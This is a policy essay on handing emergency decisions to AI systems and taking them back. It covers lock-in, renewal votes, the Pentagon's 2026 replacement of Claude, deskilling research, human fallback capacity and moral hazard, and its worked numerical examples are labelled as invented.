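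It would be better for the reviewers to report on whether the evidence supports the system, and for the elected regional council to vote on whether to keep it. Unless the report was favourable and the council voted to keep the system, it would lose its authority to act alone and could only propose placements. Patients would still get beds, and 40 coordinators would be enough to check the proposals, so the reviewers could report honestly without causing chaos the next day.

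The default matters most when the evidence is weak, as it often will be. Rouleau had 85,000 documents and still thought that reasonable people could disagree with him. If 1,500 human decisions don't show whether the system is better, ending its power to act alone means the region pays 40 salaries and perhaps loses some speed, and the council can restore that power once it has better evidence. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that blocks cyberattacks within seconds, since people can't approve its actions in time. For that kind of system, an inconclusive review should lead to a short, fixed extension while the reviewers test the system on a copy of the network.

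## When the law lapses but the dependence on AI remains

A regional council can end the bed-placement system's authority in an afternoon, but the vote doesn't bring back the staff who arranged beds by telephone. Legal expiry is the end of the authority to use an AI system. Giving the decision back to people at a given date would take money and staff, and would cause delay and errors. An institution is in operational lock-in when these together are more than it will accept, whatever the law says.

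Legal expiry and lock-in can each occur without the other:

| | The region can still go back | The region is locked in |
|---|---|---|
| **The order is in force** | In week 1 the coordinators are still in the building and could take over tomorrow | In week 30 the order is still valid, but most of the coordinators have other jobs |
| **The order has lapsed** | The coordinators have returned and place the next patient | Nobody can place next week's 3,000 patients by hand |

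If a region's order lapses while it is still locked in to the system, it can run the system unlawfully, leave patients waiting, or find another legal basis. Most would try the last option, for example through an ordinary supply contract. A rich region could still pay to get out of the lock-in, but a poor one could not. In this respect, lock-in is milder than the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

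An AI system can also outlast an emergency when nobody depends on it. In Rozenshtein's example, the monitoring left over from a 48-hour cyberattack stays on because nobody in power wants to remove it. The government could easily switch it off, since two days is too short for anyone to forget how to work without it. An expiry date that officials obeyed would solve that problem, but it would not be enough a few years later if banks had closed their own fraud departments and relied on the government's screening.

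Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, finds a similar gap between legal authority and practical control in imperial China. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors needed to get military orders to their commanders faster than the regular bureaucracy could send them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to choose which reports the emperor saw first. The emperor kept the right to decide everything, but based his decisions on what they showed him. Niu argues that AI systems that rank documents and draft decisions could gain the same kind of control. People are likely to keep relying on such a system when approving a polished draft takes much less work than checking the records behind it, because relying on it is then rational.

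### How the dependence builds up

Reassigning staff creates dependence in two places. The region needs the AI system because its coordinators have left, and the vaccination centres now need the coordinators. Calling back 100 of them would mean fewer vaccinations, so whoever runs the centres will object. At the next budget, the treasury may abolish the empty posts at the desk, and the region would then need permission to hire before it could recruit.

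Other software comes to rely on the AI system too. Hospitals that used to answer the coordinators' calls might start sending their bed counts straight to the system, in a format only it can read. Something like this happened with Maven, a Palantir platform that the US military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Maven relied on many prompts and automated workflows that people had built with a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic. Replacing Anthropic's model therefore meant rebuilding parts of Maven.

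Contracts can also make it harder to stop using an AI system. A region that buys one in the first week of an epidemic may sign for three years, with a fee for leaving early, and may not notice that the supplier owns the placement records. If the emergency order lapses after six months, the region still owes two and a half years of payments, and it would be hard to explain to voters why it is paying for a system it cannot use.

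The work can also grow beyond what people could do. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If commanders got used to having a new plan of that size every working day, going back to the old method would take about 500 planners, in ten teams working in parallel. Some automated work was never done by people. Rozenshtein cites the self-regulator of the American brokerage industry, which uses algorithms to watch 600 billion transactions a day.

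In the bed-placement example, doctors might start asking for a new placement whenever a better bed became free, since the system answers in a second. If that raised the total from 3,000 to 4,500 placements a week, doing the work without the system would take 180 coordinators. The desk would be 60 short even if all 120 of the original coordinators came back.

Officials may also write the system's outputs into other rules. For example, the ambulance service might tell crews to drive to whichever hospital has the highest match score, and the region might pay hospitals partly according to those scores. Coordinators don't produce scores, so the region could not return the decision to them without also changing the ambulance and payment rules. The legal directives tied to Israel's state of emergency make it hard to end for the same reason.

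Finally, officials can argue that more people would die if the decisions went back to humans. This may well be true, and it is very hard to vote against, because newspapers can count the deaths that follow a withdrawal but the benefit of having people decide can't be counted. The other kinds of dependence make the argument stronger over time, since a system that was no better than the coordinators in January could be saving lives by July only because the coordinators have gone.

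### A voting model

An invented model illustrates how growing dependence on AI affects Ackerman's rule that each renewal needs a larger majority. In a 100-seat chamber, members' dislike of the emergency grant is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the difficulty of returning decisions to people is scored on the same scale. Each member votes to renew if the difficulty is higher than their dislike, so a difficulty of 55 produces 55 votes for renewal.

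| Date of vote | Votes needed | If the cost stays at 55 | If the cost keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 51 | 55 votes: renewed | 55 votes: renewed |
| 8 March | 60 | 55 votes: lapses | 65 votes: renewed |
| 8 May | 70 | | 75 votes: renewed |
| 8 July | 80 | | 85 votes: renewed |

If the cost of return stays constant, the rule works as Ackerman intended and the grant ends in March. If the cost rises, the grant survives every vote. No member likes it any better than in January, but those who would have ended it in March keep it because stopping has become worse. The cost has to rise by only five points a month to stay ahead of the threshold. Since the threshold never goes above 80, a grant whose cost of return settled at 85 could continue indefinitely.

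A slightly slower rise causes a different problem. If the cost reached only 78 by July, 78 members would vote to renew but the grant would still lapse, so 22 members could end a service that the other 78 wanted to keep. Ackerman accepted this kind of veto for detention, but in the bed-placement example 3,000 patients would need beds that week and there would be hardly anyone to place them.

The result depends on members' dislike staying the same, but Ackerman would expect it to grow. If every member's dislike rose by ten points before the March vote, a cost of 65 would again produce only 55 votes, and the grant would lapse on schedule. Dislike could rise that much if the system visibly harmed people, but this is less likely if few patients ever discover its mistakes. The model also assumes that members know the true cost. In practice they would probably get their estimate from the ministry,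 which wants to keep the system and so has a reason to exaggerate.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US government tried to remove an AI supplier at short notice in 2026. Anthropic wanted its military contracts to bar the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology, as quoted in the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. The order allowed six months to phase out existing uses. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider.

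The military was using Claude in the war with Iran at the time. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month to start moving those operations to another system (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Air Force Times reported that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others were deliberately slow to comply because they were still using Claude or expected the dispute to end. The head of one defence contractor predicted that certifying replacement systems could take 12 to 18 months.

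The change went faster than that. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* noted that the Pentagon's target for full removal had slipped to the end of September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Sankar said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. Michael was defending his department's policy and Sankar's company sells Maven, so both had reasons to describe the change as smooth. But even if they left out some trouble, the Pentagon seems to have replaced a deeply embedded supplier in a little over seven months, in a year when it fought a war.

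The removal continued while the legal position changed. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a ruling of 27 August in which a federal judge struck down the government's blacklisting of Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon had also blacklisted the company under a second law, and an appeals court sided with the government in September, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026).

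The Pentagon's experience is encouraging about changing AI suppliers, but we can learn little from it about returning decisions to people. Models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, along with some that anyone can download, replaced Claude. The closest the Pentagon came to going back to older methods was staff using Excel, and an official involved called the whole change wasteful. Michael's main lesson was that the Pentagon should not have relied on a single model. Using several protects it against losing a supplier, but probably also makes the military more willing to depend on AI in general.

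Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on the old model takes much longer. Replacing an AI system with people would take longer still. The region's technicians could cut off the bed-placement system in a few minutes, but about 18 patients would need a bed in the next hour. If it took four weeks to bring the coordinators back, 12,000 patients would need beds before then.

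### Chinese models in American companies

Companies have run into similar difficulties without an emergency. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Republican chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

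The chairmen argue that AI models will be harder to remove than telecoms equipment because they are harder to find. A company can download a model, rename it and build it into another product. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that the maker of the coding platform Cursor did this with a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that the public learned of it only after an independent developer identified the model. An agency that doesn't know which models its software contains can't estimate what it would cost to go back to working without them. The report therefore recommends an "AI bill of materials" (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026) to help buyers identify the models in a product and where they came from.

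The companies' own figures are less alarming than the comparison with Huawei. The delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Dependence seems to be determined more by how deeply a company has built a model into its systems than by how many models it uses. Spending is also a poor measure of dependence, since DoorDash had no contract with any of the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing.

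### Whether the system is simply better

People may keep an AI system after a crisis simply because it helps them do the work better. A hospital can't function without electricity, and nobody thinks the law should make it practise with gas lamps. On this view, going back is hard mostly because the system is so useful, and forcing the region to do so would harm patients for the sake of a principle.

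Some dependence is certainly of this kind, but users' opinions are weak evidence of it because people tend to prefer the tool they already know. In March, many Pentagon staff and contractors said Claude was better than the alternatives. By September, according to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok much faster, but Michael had a policy to defend, and the competing models had improved in the meantime. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference mainly to those systems' lack of features such as AI agents.

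A lack of reported failures is also weak evidence. Niu compared many countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitized governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that these governments may resolve failures internally, out of public view. They may also have fewer failures, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

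It is more useful to compare the system with a fully staffed desk than with what remains of the desk after the epidemic. The figures in this invented example are deaths among 3,000 patients a week.

| Who places the patients | Death rate | Deaths per week |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | 3.5% | 105 |
| A full desk of 120 coordinators | 4% | 120 |
| The 60 coordinators still available | 5.5% | 165 |

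The region could truthfully announce that going back would cause 60 more deaths a week, but only 15 of those would reflect the system's advantage over coordinators. The other 45 would happen because half the coordinators are gone, and the region could prevent them by hiring. The region could estimate how a fully staffed desk would perform from the random share of placements left to coordinators during the crisis, as long as it allowed for the beds that the system frees for everyone.

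The council could also ask whether it would buy the system at today's price if it still had 120 trained coordinators. If so, it has a good reason to keep the system, however hard it would be to leave. If the only reason to keep the system is that the coordinators have gone, the region is locked in to a system it would not otherwise choose. The supplier's next price rise would be another test, because a region that would pay 40 percent more without considering alternatives has probably lost the ability to leave.

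A system can be better than people and still leave the region dependent on it. The 15 lives saved each week would be a strong argument for renewing the system through an ordinary vote, but not for giving up the ability to stop using it, because the supplier could go out of business or a later version could be worse.

### Keeping the cost of return down

The simplest safeguard is to cap the system's share of the work. If the order let it place at most 80 percent of patients, 24 coordinators would stay at the desk and place the other 600 a week. The region could then rebuild from a working office with current telephone numbers. The drawback is that the vaccination centres would have 24 fewer people during the epidemic. A separate limit on total placements, which only the council could raise, would keep the workload within what a fully staffed desk could handle.

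The region should also plan and pay for its exit from the start. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic only after it had decided to remove the company. An exit plan would record that information in advance, along with an independent estimate of the cost of return, updated before each renewal vote. Members could then see the cost rising from 55 to 65 while they could still reduce it. Funding the exit need not be expensive. If a coordinator costs €1,000 a week, paying the other 96 for eight weeks while they return to the desk would cost €768,000. A charge of €25 on each of the system's 2,400 weekly placements would cover that in 13 weeks.

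Short contracts remove the penalty for leaving early and give the region regular chances to renegotiate. The supplier will probably charge more for them, and DoorDash's six-month estimate shows that leaving can be hard for a company even without a contract. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the service running during a handover, so that the region does not have to negotiate this in the middle of a dispute. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic's chief executive said the company had discussed a "smooth transition" with officials (Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

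Staged withdrawal would do most to restore the power of a renewal vote. After losing a vote, the region could first limit the system to proposing placements. It could then return one district at a time to the coordinators, starting with the district that the 24 at the desk could already handle and adding the other four over 12 weeks. In the voting model, members who face only the start of this withdrawal in July might put the cost at 40 instead of 85. The government would then get 40 of the 80 votes it needed, and the 60 members voting against renewal would end the system's power to act alone without depriving anyone of a bed. The order would have to set a date for each stage and require a new vote to postpone it. Otherwise, the region could stop at the first stage and never bring back the remaining coordinators.

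## Keeping people able to take the decisions back

A staged withdrawal gives the region 12 weeks to rebuild its desk, but a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy could shut down the bed-placement system overnight. Human fallback capacity is the share of the work that trained people could take over immediately if that happened. It depends on how many people are available, how well they can still do the work, whether they can get the information they need, and whether they have the authority to act.

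### Working out the capacity

Suppose 40 of the 120 coordinators are still at the desk when the system fails, and lack of practice has cut their pace to 80 percent of the old rate, or 20 placements a week each. They can place 800 patients a week, 27 percent of the usual 3,000. To cover 60 percent, or 1,800 patients, the region would need 90 people at that pace, or 72 at the old rate.

In this example, the missing staff matter far more than the lost skill. The 80 coordinators who left would have placed 2,000 patients a week, while the 40 who stayed place only 200 fewer a week because they work more slowly. But pace is only part of skill, and a coordinator who is out of practice might work as fast as ever but choose worse beds.

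Even a fully staffed desk can be useless if its coordinators lack information or authority. If half the hospitals report their free beds only to the AI system, the coordinators can't fill those beds. If the emergency order lets only the system's operator assign beds, a ward could refuse any patient a coordinator sends.

Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, learned its fallback capacity when its flight-planning software shut down on 28 August 2023. The software could not process a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, because a waypoint in North Dakota and another in France shared the code DVL. The backup system processed the plan in the same way and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), staff could then enter about 60 flight plans an hour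 by hand, or 7.5 percent of the roughly 800 in a busy hour.

The main control centre had only seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans the software rejected. A second centre also had terminals, but nobody there had learned to enter a full plan. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The software was not AI, but the backup's failure is a warning for any region that intends to rely on a second AI system instead of people, because two systems built on the same model could fail on the same patient record.

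### Whether skill fades when AI does the work

People worried about losing skills to machines long before modern AI. The usual example is airline pilots, who leave much of their flying to autopilots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats aviation as a template for what AI might do, but also cites a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI switched on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did many procedures without it. In the three months before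 the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but AI may not have caused it. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the drop. The study also lacks data on how long doctors spent looking, and the average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly.

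Even with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Their loss of skill may have also affected the procedures they did with AI, but a change in the patients or the workload could explain the lower rate too.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, and after its removal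 their results did not differ significantly from where they had started.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection of adenomas without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at it before kept improving. The study included 53 doctors and was not randomized (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Three years of ordinary experience could also have hidden some loss of skill.

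The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients, so the Polish decline might be temporary. The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. The Polish decline, if real, is a relative fall of about 21 percent, as *Augmentation or erosion?* calculates, which is close to the 20 percent assumed for the coordinators.

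Experiments have found that people do worse on their own after only minutes of using a chatbot. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In one, half the participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 fraction problems, then lost access without warning for the last three. They solved 71 percent of those three, while people who never had the AI solved 77 percent. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57 percent against 74, but its rules for excluding participants may have kept more weak ones in the AI group.

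How people used the AI seems to matter. Those who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use it, so the comparison doesn't prove that hints are harmless. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

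People don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the participants in the chatbot experiments had probably practised less or stopped expecting to make an effort. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people learn a skill than of how they lose one. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers had to learn something new. Those who used AI scored 17 percent lower on a later test without it, and those who had delegated the work to it scored lowest.

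### Weeks or years

The research doesn't establish how long a crisis handoff can last before skill is at risk. The Polish drop appeared within about three months, but the Norwegian doctors used AI for months without measurable harm, and the doctors in the three-year study kept their skill while AI was in half of the rooms. All these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, whereas a coordinator in a vaccination centre places no patients. None of these studies followed people who had stopped doing the work.

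If the handoff lasts only a few weeks, the region should probably worry most about keeping its staff, since people with years of experience are unlikely to forget how to do the job that quickly. Over several years, loss of skill becomes a larger part of the problem because experienced coordinators retire. If their replacements train by approving the system's proposals, the developers' results suggest they may never learn to do the job unaided.

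The region could measure this by testing each coordinator, with the system switched off, on five old cases the day the handoff begins and on five comparable ones every three months. Five cases are too few to judge one person reliably, but 72 coordinators would produce 360 answers each time, enough to reveal a large decline. A panel of senior coordinators would have to agree beforehand on which beds were acceptable for each case.

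### When people had to take over

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, ruined communication devices at substations, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, found that the companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. Operators had to intervene by hand on site, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*.

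The Ukrainian companies still had people who knew how to work the equipment and were allowed to do so. The attackers mainly deprived them of information and remote control. Power returned much sooner than normal operations did. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert issued two months later, reported that all three companies were still running under constraints.

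Hospitals in south-east London were disrupted for much longer after criminals attacked Synnovis, the company that runs their blood tests, with ransomware on 3 June 2024. Without the digital system, they had to use a simpler but slower process and could do fewer tests, according to *Ransomware*, by the defence think tank RUSI. They also could not match patients' blood types for transfusions in the usual way. About ten weeks after the attack, capacity was still only around 85 percent of normal, according to NHS England's *Weekly Data*. Tonkin's *cybersecurity cracks in the system* reports that services took more than three months to mostly recover.

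The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments (NHS England, *Synnovis cyber incident*, 2025). At least two patients suffered long-term or permanent harm (Digital Health, *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm*, 2025). One mental health trust was still using manual workarounds in 2026. The Record reports that the trust warned of copying errors and mistaken identities, and by January had logged 122 safety incidents involving wrong, missing or late results.

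Neither attack hit an AI system, but they suggest that how well people can take over depends on the type of work. An operator can close a breaker without knowing whose homes it supplies, while a laboratory has to match every sample with the right patient. Bed placement is more like the laboratory's work, because coordinators who lost the patient records along with the AI system might be able to phone every ward and still not know which patients to send there.

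### What it costs to keep people in practice

Suppose the region wants 72 coordinators to stay in practice, enough to place 60 percent of patients. The table compares five ways to help. All the prices are invented, including the €1,000 a week per coordinator used earlier.

| Measure | How the region would do it | Cost per week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of cases always left to people | 24 coordinators place a random fifth of patients, and all 72 take turns | €24,000 | Those patients may get worse placements |
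| Scheduled manual shifts | 24 coordinators place all the patients of one district, then move to the next after a month | €24,000 | One district carries all the risk at a time |
| Surprise drills | Every 13 weeks, all 72 spend half a day placing imaginary patients | About €550 | Half a day is too short to rebuild a lost skill |
| Reserve roster | The 48 people away from the desk each get €50 a week for agreeing to return within a day | €2,400 | It keeps people available but not practised |
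| Printed procedures | One coordinator spends a day a week updating forms and telephone numbers | €200 | Nobody learns judgment from a form |

The human share and the manual shifts would use the same 24 people, so the region could alternate between them. Either would keep them away from the vaccination centres, and in an epidemic that may matter more than the money. A random share gives coordinators a normal mix of easy and difficult patients. They need the difficult ones because people may have to step in when the crisis is unlike anything in the system's training data. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a report by European science academies, listed such new situations among those AI was not yet well suited to.

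Manual shifts also help by making everyone else practise. Ward nurses have to answer the coordinators' calls, and hospitals have to report their beds in a form that people can read. But nobody knows whether one week in three at the desk is enough to maintain a coordinator's skill. The Polish doctors did 47 percent of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell.

If the system saves one patient in 200, as in the earlier invented comparison, leaving 600 placements a week to people would mean about three more deaths a week. A region could hardly justify that to keep its coordinators in practice. It could instead have coordinators choose a bed first, then see the system's choice and change their own if they wish. Radiologists sometimes use AI this way when they look for lung nodules. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* argues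 that reading the scan independently first preserves their skill. It reports that this takes about 78 seconds longer per case, although the difference was not statistically significant. For a coordinator with 25 patients a week, that would add about half an hour.

Asking coordinators to choose first also fits the experiments in which people who got direct answers did worst. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that AI assistants that hold back answers can prevent loss of skill, but researchers have yet to show that people who use them end up more skilled than people who had no AI. The region should therefore expect this method to preserve skill at best. For its later review, the region would still need a smaller share of decisions made without AI.

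Drills are cheap and mainly useful for finding gaps. A drill at NATS's second centre would have revealed that nobody there could enter a full flight plan. Drills should be unannounced, because managers who know the date will put their best people at the desk. CISA advises organisations to assume in their plans that the compromised control system is actively working against safe operation. Staff could therefore face false bed counts on the screen in one drill and jammed telephone lines, as at the Ukrainian call centre, in another.

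A reserve roster needs an agreement, signed before the crisis, that obliges the vaccination centres to release people. The same document can restore the coordinators' authority to assign beds as soon as the system fails, so nobody has to wait for a new order. This costs almost nothing. Printed procedures are similarly cheap, but the London trust's experience suggests that each form should identify the patient in two ways and that a second person should check it.

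### When people are too slow

For some work, no number of trained people would be enough. If a missile will land in 20 seconds and a crew needs a minute to aim by hand, hiring more crews won't help. Taking such decisions back from AI would mean accepting a reduced service or none.

People can often slow the work to a pace they can manage. When NATS's software failed, flight restrictions limited the number of aircraft to what controllers could safely handle. Thousands of people were stranded or delayed, but the Civil Aviation Authority's reviewers found no safety incidents directly resulting from the failure. An engineer could similarly run a gas pipeline at lower pressure, so that someone had minutes rather than seconds to close a valve after a leak. SANS and E-ISAC recommend being able to run a damaged power grid as separate islands while engineers recover the rest.

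Other work can't be done more slowly. An incoming missile can't be delayed, so without the interceptor system the only plan is to warn people and get them into shelters.

A reduced service also needs a rule for the work people can't do. If 40 coordinators placed 800 patients a week, another 2,200 would still need beds. The coordinators could take the patients who are hardest to place, such as those who need a specialist ward, while ambulances took everyone else to the nearest hospital. Some hospitals would overflow, and patients would have to move again. This arrangement would be crude, but much better than having to invent one during the crisis.

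Before the handoff, the plan should state how much service would remain, who would go without, who may order the change, and how long the region could cope. An independent body should test the plan in a drill and publish the result before the first vote on the emergency order. Members who approve a system in January expecting that they can end it in March need to know whether ending it would mean slower decisions by people or no service at all.

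## Whether a promise of reversal leads to more delegation

A council may approve an AI system in January that it would otherwise have refused if it expects to be able to end the system's authority in March. If so, expiry dates and exit plans could increase the number of decisions that people hand over. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risks because they feel protected, as when a driver with theft insurance stops locking the car. Here the protection is the promise that people will get the decision back, which may protect them less than officials think.

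The argument has four steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| A grant that can be reversed looks cheaper than a permanent one | Budgets or forecasts that leave out what happens after the end date |
| Officials therefore grant more, sooner and at a higher level of delegation | Similar officials choosing with and without a promise of reversal |
| Decisions return to people less often than officials expected | Officials' written forecasts, compared with what happened |
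| The promise therefore raises the total that people hand over for good | Counts of permanent handoffs with and without the promise |

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because a safeguard that works only half the time still returns some decisions to people.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose the region gains 10 from letting the bed-placement system act alone during the epidemic, but loses 40 if the coordinators never get the decision back. The handoff is worthwhile only if the chance of return is above 75 percent. An official who believes the chance is 90 percent expects a gain of 6 and accepts. If the true chance is 50 percent, the expected result is a loss of 10.

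Milder levels of delegation gain less and risk less. The last three columns give the expected result at different chances of return.

| Level of delegation | Gain | Loss if permanent | 90% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | 10 | 40 | 6 | 0 | −10 |
| Proposes a default | 7 | 14 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Advises | 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

An official who believes the chance of reversal is 90 percent will let the system act alone. But the true chance is 50 percent, and the region would have done best to use the system only for advice.

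A safeguard can improve the odds of return and still leave the region worse off. Suppose that without an expiry date the chance of return is 30 percent, but the official believes it is 50 percent and refuses to let the system act alone. An expiry date raises the true chance to 50 percent and the official's estimate to 90 percent. The official now lets the system act alone, and the region goes from no gain or loss to an expected loss of 10.

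Expiry dates could increase the number of permanent handoffs, depending on how much more the region delegates because of them. If the region would accept ten handoffs without expiry dates, seven would become permanent. With expiry dates, half would become permanent, so the region would have to accept more than 14 for more than seven to become permanent.

Officials can also delegate too much without being overconfident. A minister who expects to leave office before the losses occur might count only 10 of the 40. Even with a perfect forecast, that minister would accept any chance of return above zero.

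### "If you build it, they will come"

In 1952 the US Supreme Court stopped President Truman from using emergency authority to seize the country's steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson warned in that case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Diamond notes that Chief Justice John Roberts echoed the warning in the February 2026 tariff ruling.

The American record supports Jackson only in part. Earlier presidents had broadly the same powers as Trump, but according to Diamond, they mostly reserved them for genuine crises, except when imposing foreign sanctions. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued emergency orders at close to the pace of the COVID-19 peak, without a comparable crisis. The powers made this possible, but they don't explain why earlier presidents held back.

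Ackerman shared this worry, which he put as "If you build it, they will come." He considered leaving the law vague as one answer. Under that approach, judges and scholars cast doubt on almost every emergency power in quiet times, which makes officials hesitate. When a real crisis comes, judges let the government act, then spend the following decades repudiating what they allowed.

He replied that this works only if serious crises are decades apart. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the government's wartime treatment of Japanese Americans, who had been sent to camps. Even Justice Hugo Black, a noted defender of civil liberties, sided with the government. No president formally rescinded the order behind the camps until 1976, and Congress did not compensate the prisoners until 1988. If attacks came every few years, the next one would come long before the government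 had corrected its response to the last.

This is a good answer to people who prefer vague law, but it doesn't show that clear law would prevent overuse. To prevent overuse, Ackerman relied on renewal votes that get harder to win. Those votes could encourage delegation, because members can more safely support an emergency at first if they can end it later. Ackerman saw no harm in this early support, since the measure would pass anyway. But if only 45 members in 100 would support an AI system without a promised way out, it would pass only because of the extra votes.

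### What makes governments declare emergencies

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when the constitution makes declaring one easy, for example by requiring nobody's approval. The paper found no such effect for emergencies over political turmoil.

They also found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. This seems to contradict Ackerman's worry, but it is weak evidence because it is a simple comparison of countries that may differ in other ways. Countries without constitutional provisions also usually declare emergencies under ordinary statutes, so they have emergency powers too.

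The pandemic allowed a closer comparison, because nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, about half the world's governments (99) had declared an emergency over COVID-19. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that the extra powers a government would gain strongly predicted a declaration, while the ease of declaring one did not. Its results also show that governments with more known infections were more likely to declare an emergency, so its conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant goes too far.

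Governments that could already rule by decree had less need to declare an emergency. Among democracies with weak decree powers, 79 percent declared one. Among those with strong decree powers, 60 percent did so where a declaration would add a lot of power, and 41 percent where it would add little. Argentina's president declared no state of emergency but issued about 50 emergency decrees. Counting only formal emergency handoffs to AI could similarly understate delegation if agencies simply bought the systems.

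Public opinion can also deter governments from declaring emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, found fewer declarations in election years across 79 countries, presumably because governments expected them to be unpopular. Elections would probably do less to deter a government from adopting an AI system that finds hospital beds faster, because voters would have less reason to object.

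These studies measured how governments respond to which powers are available and how easy they are to get, but did not test whether a promise to give the powers back makes governments take more.

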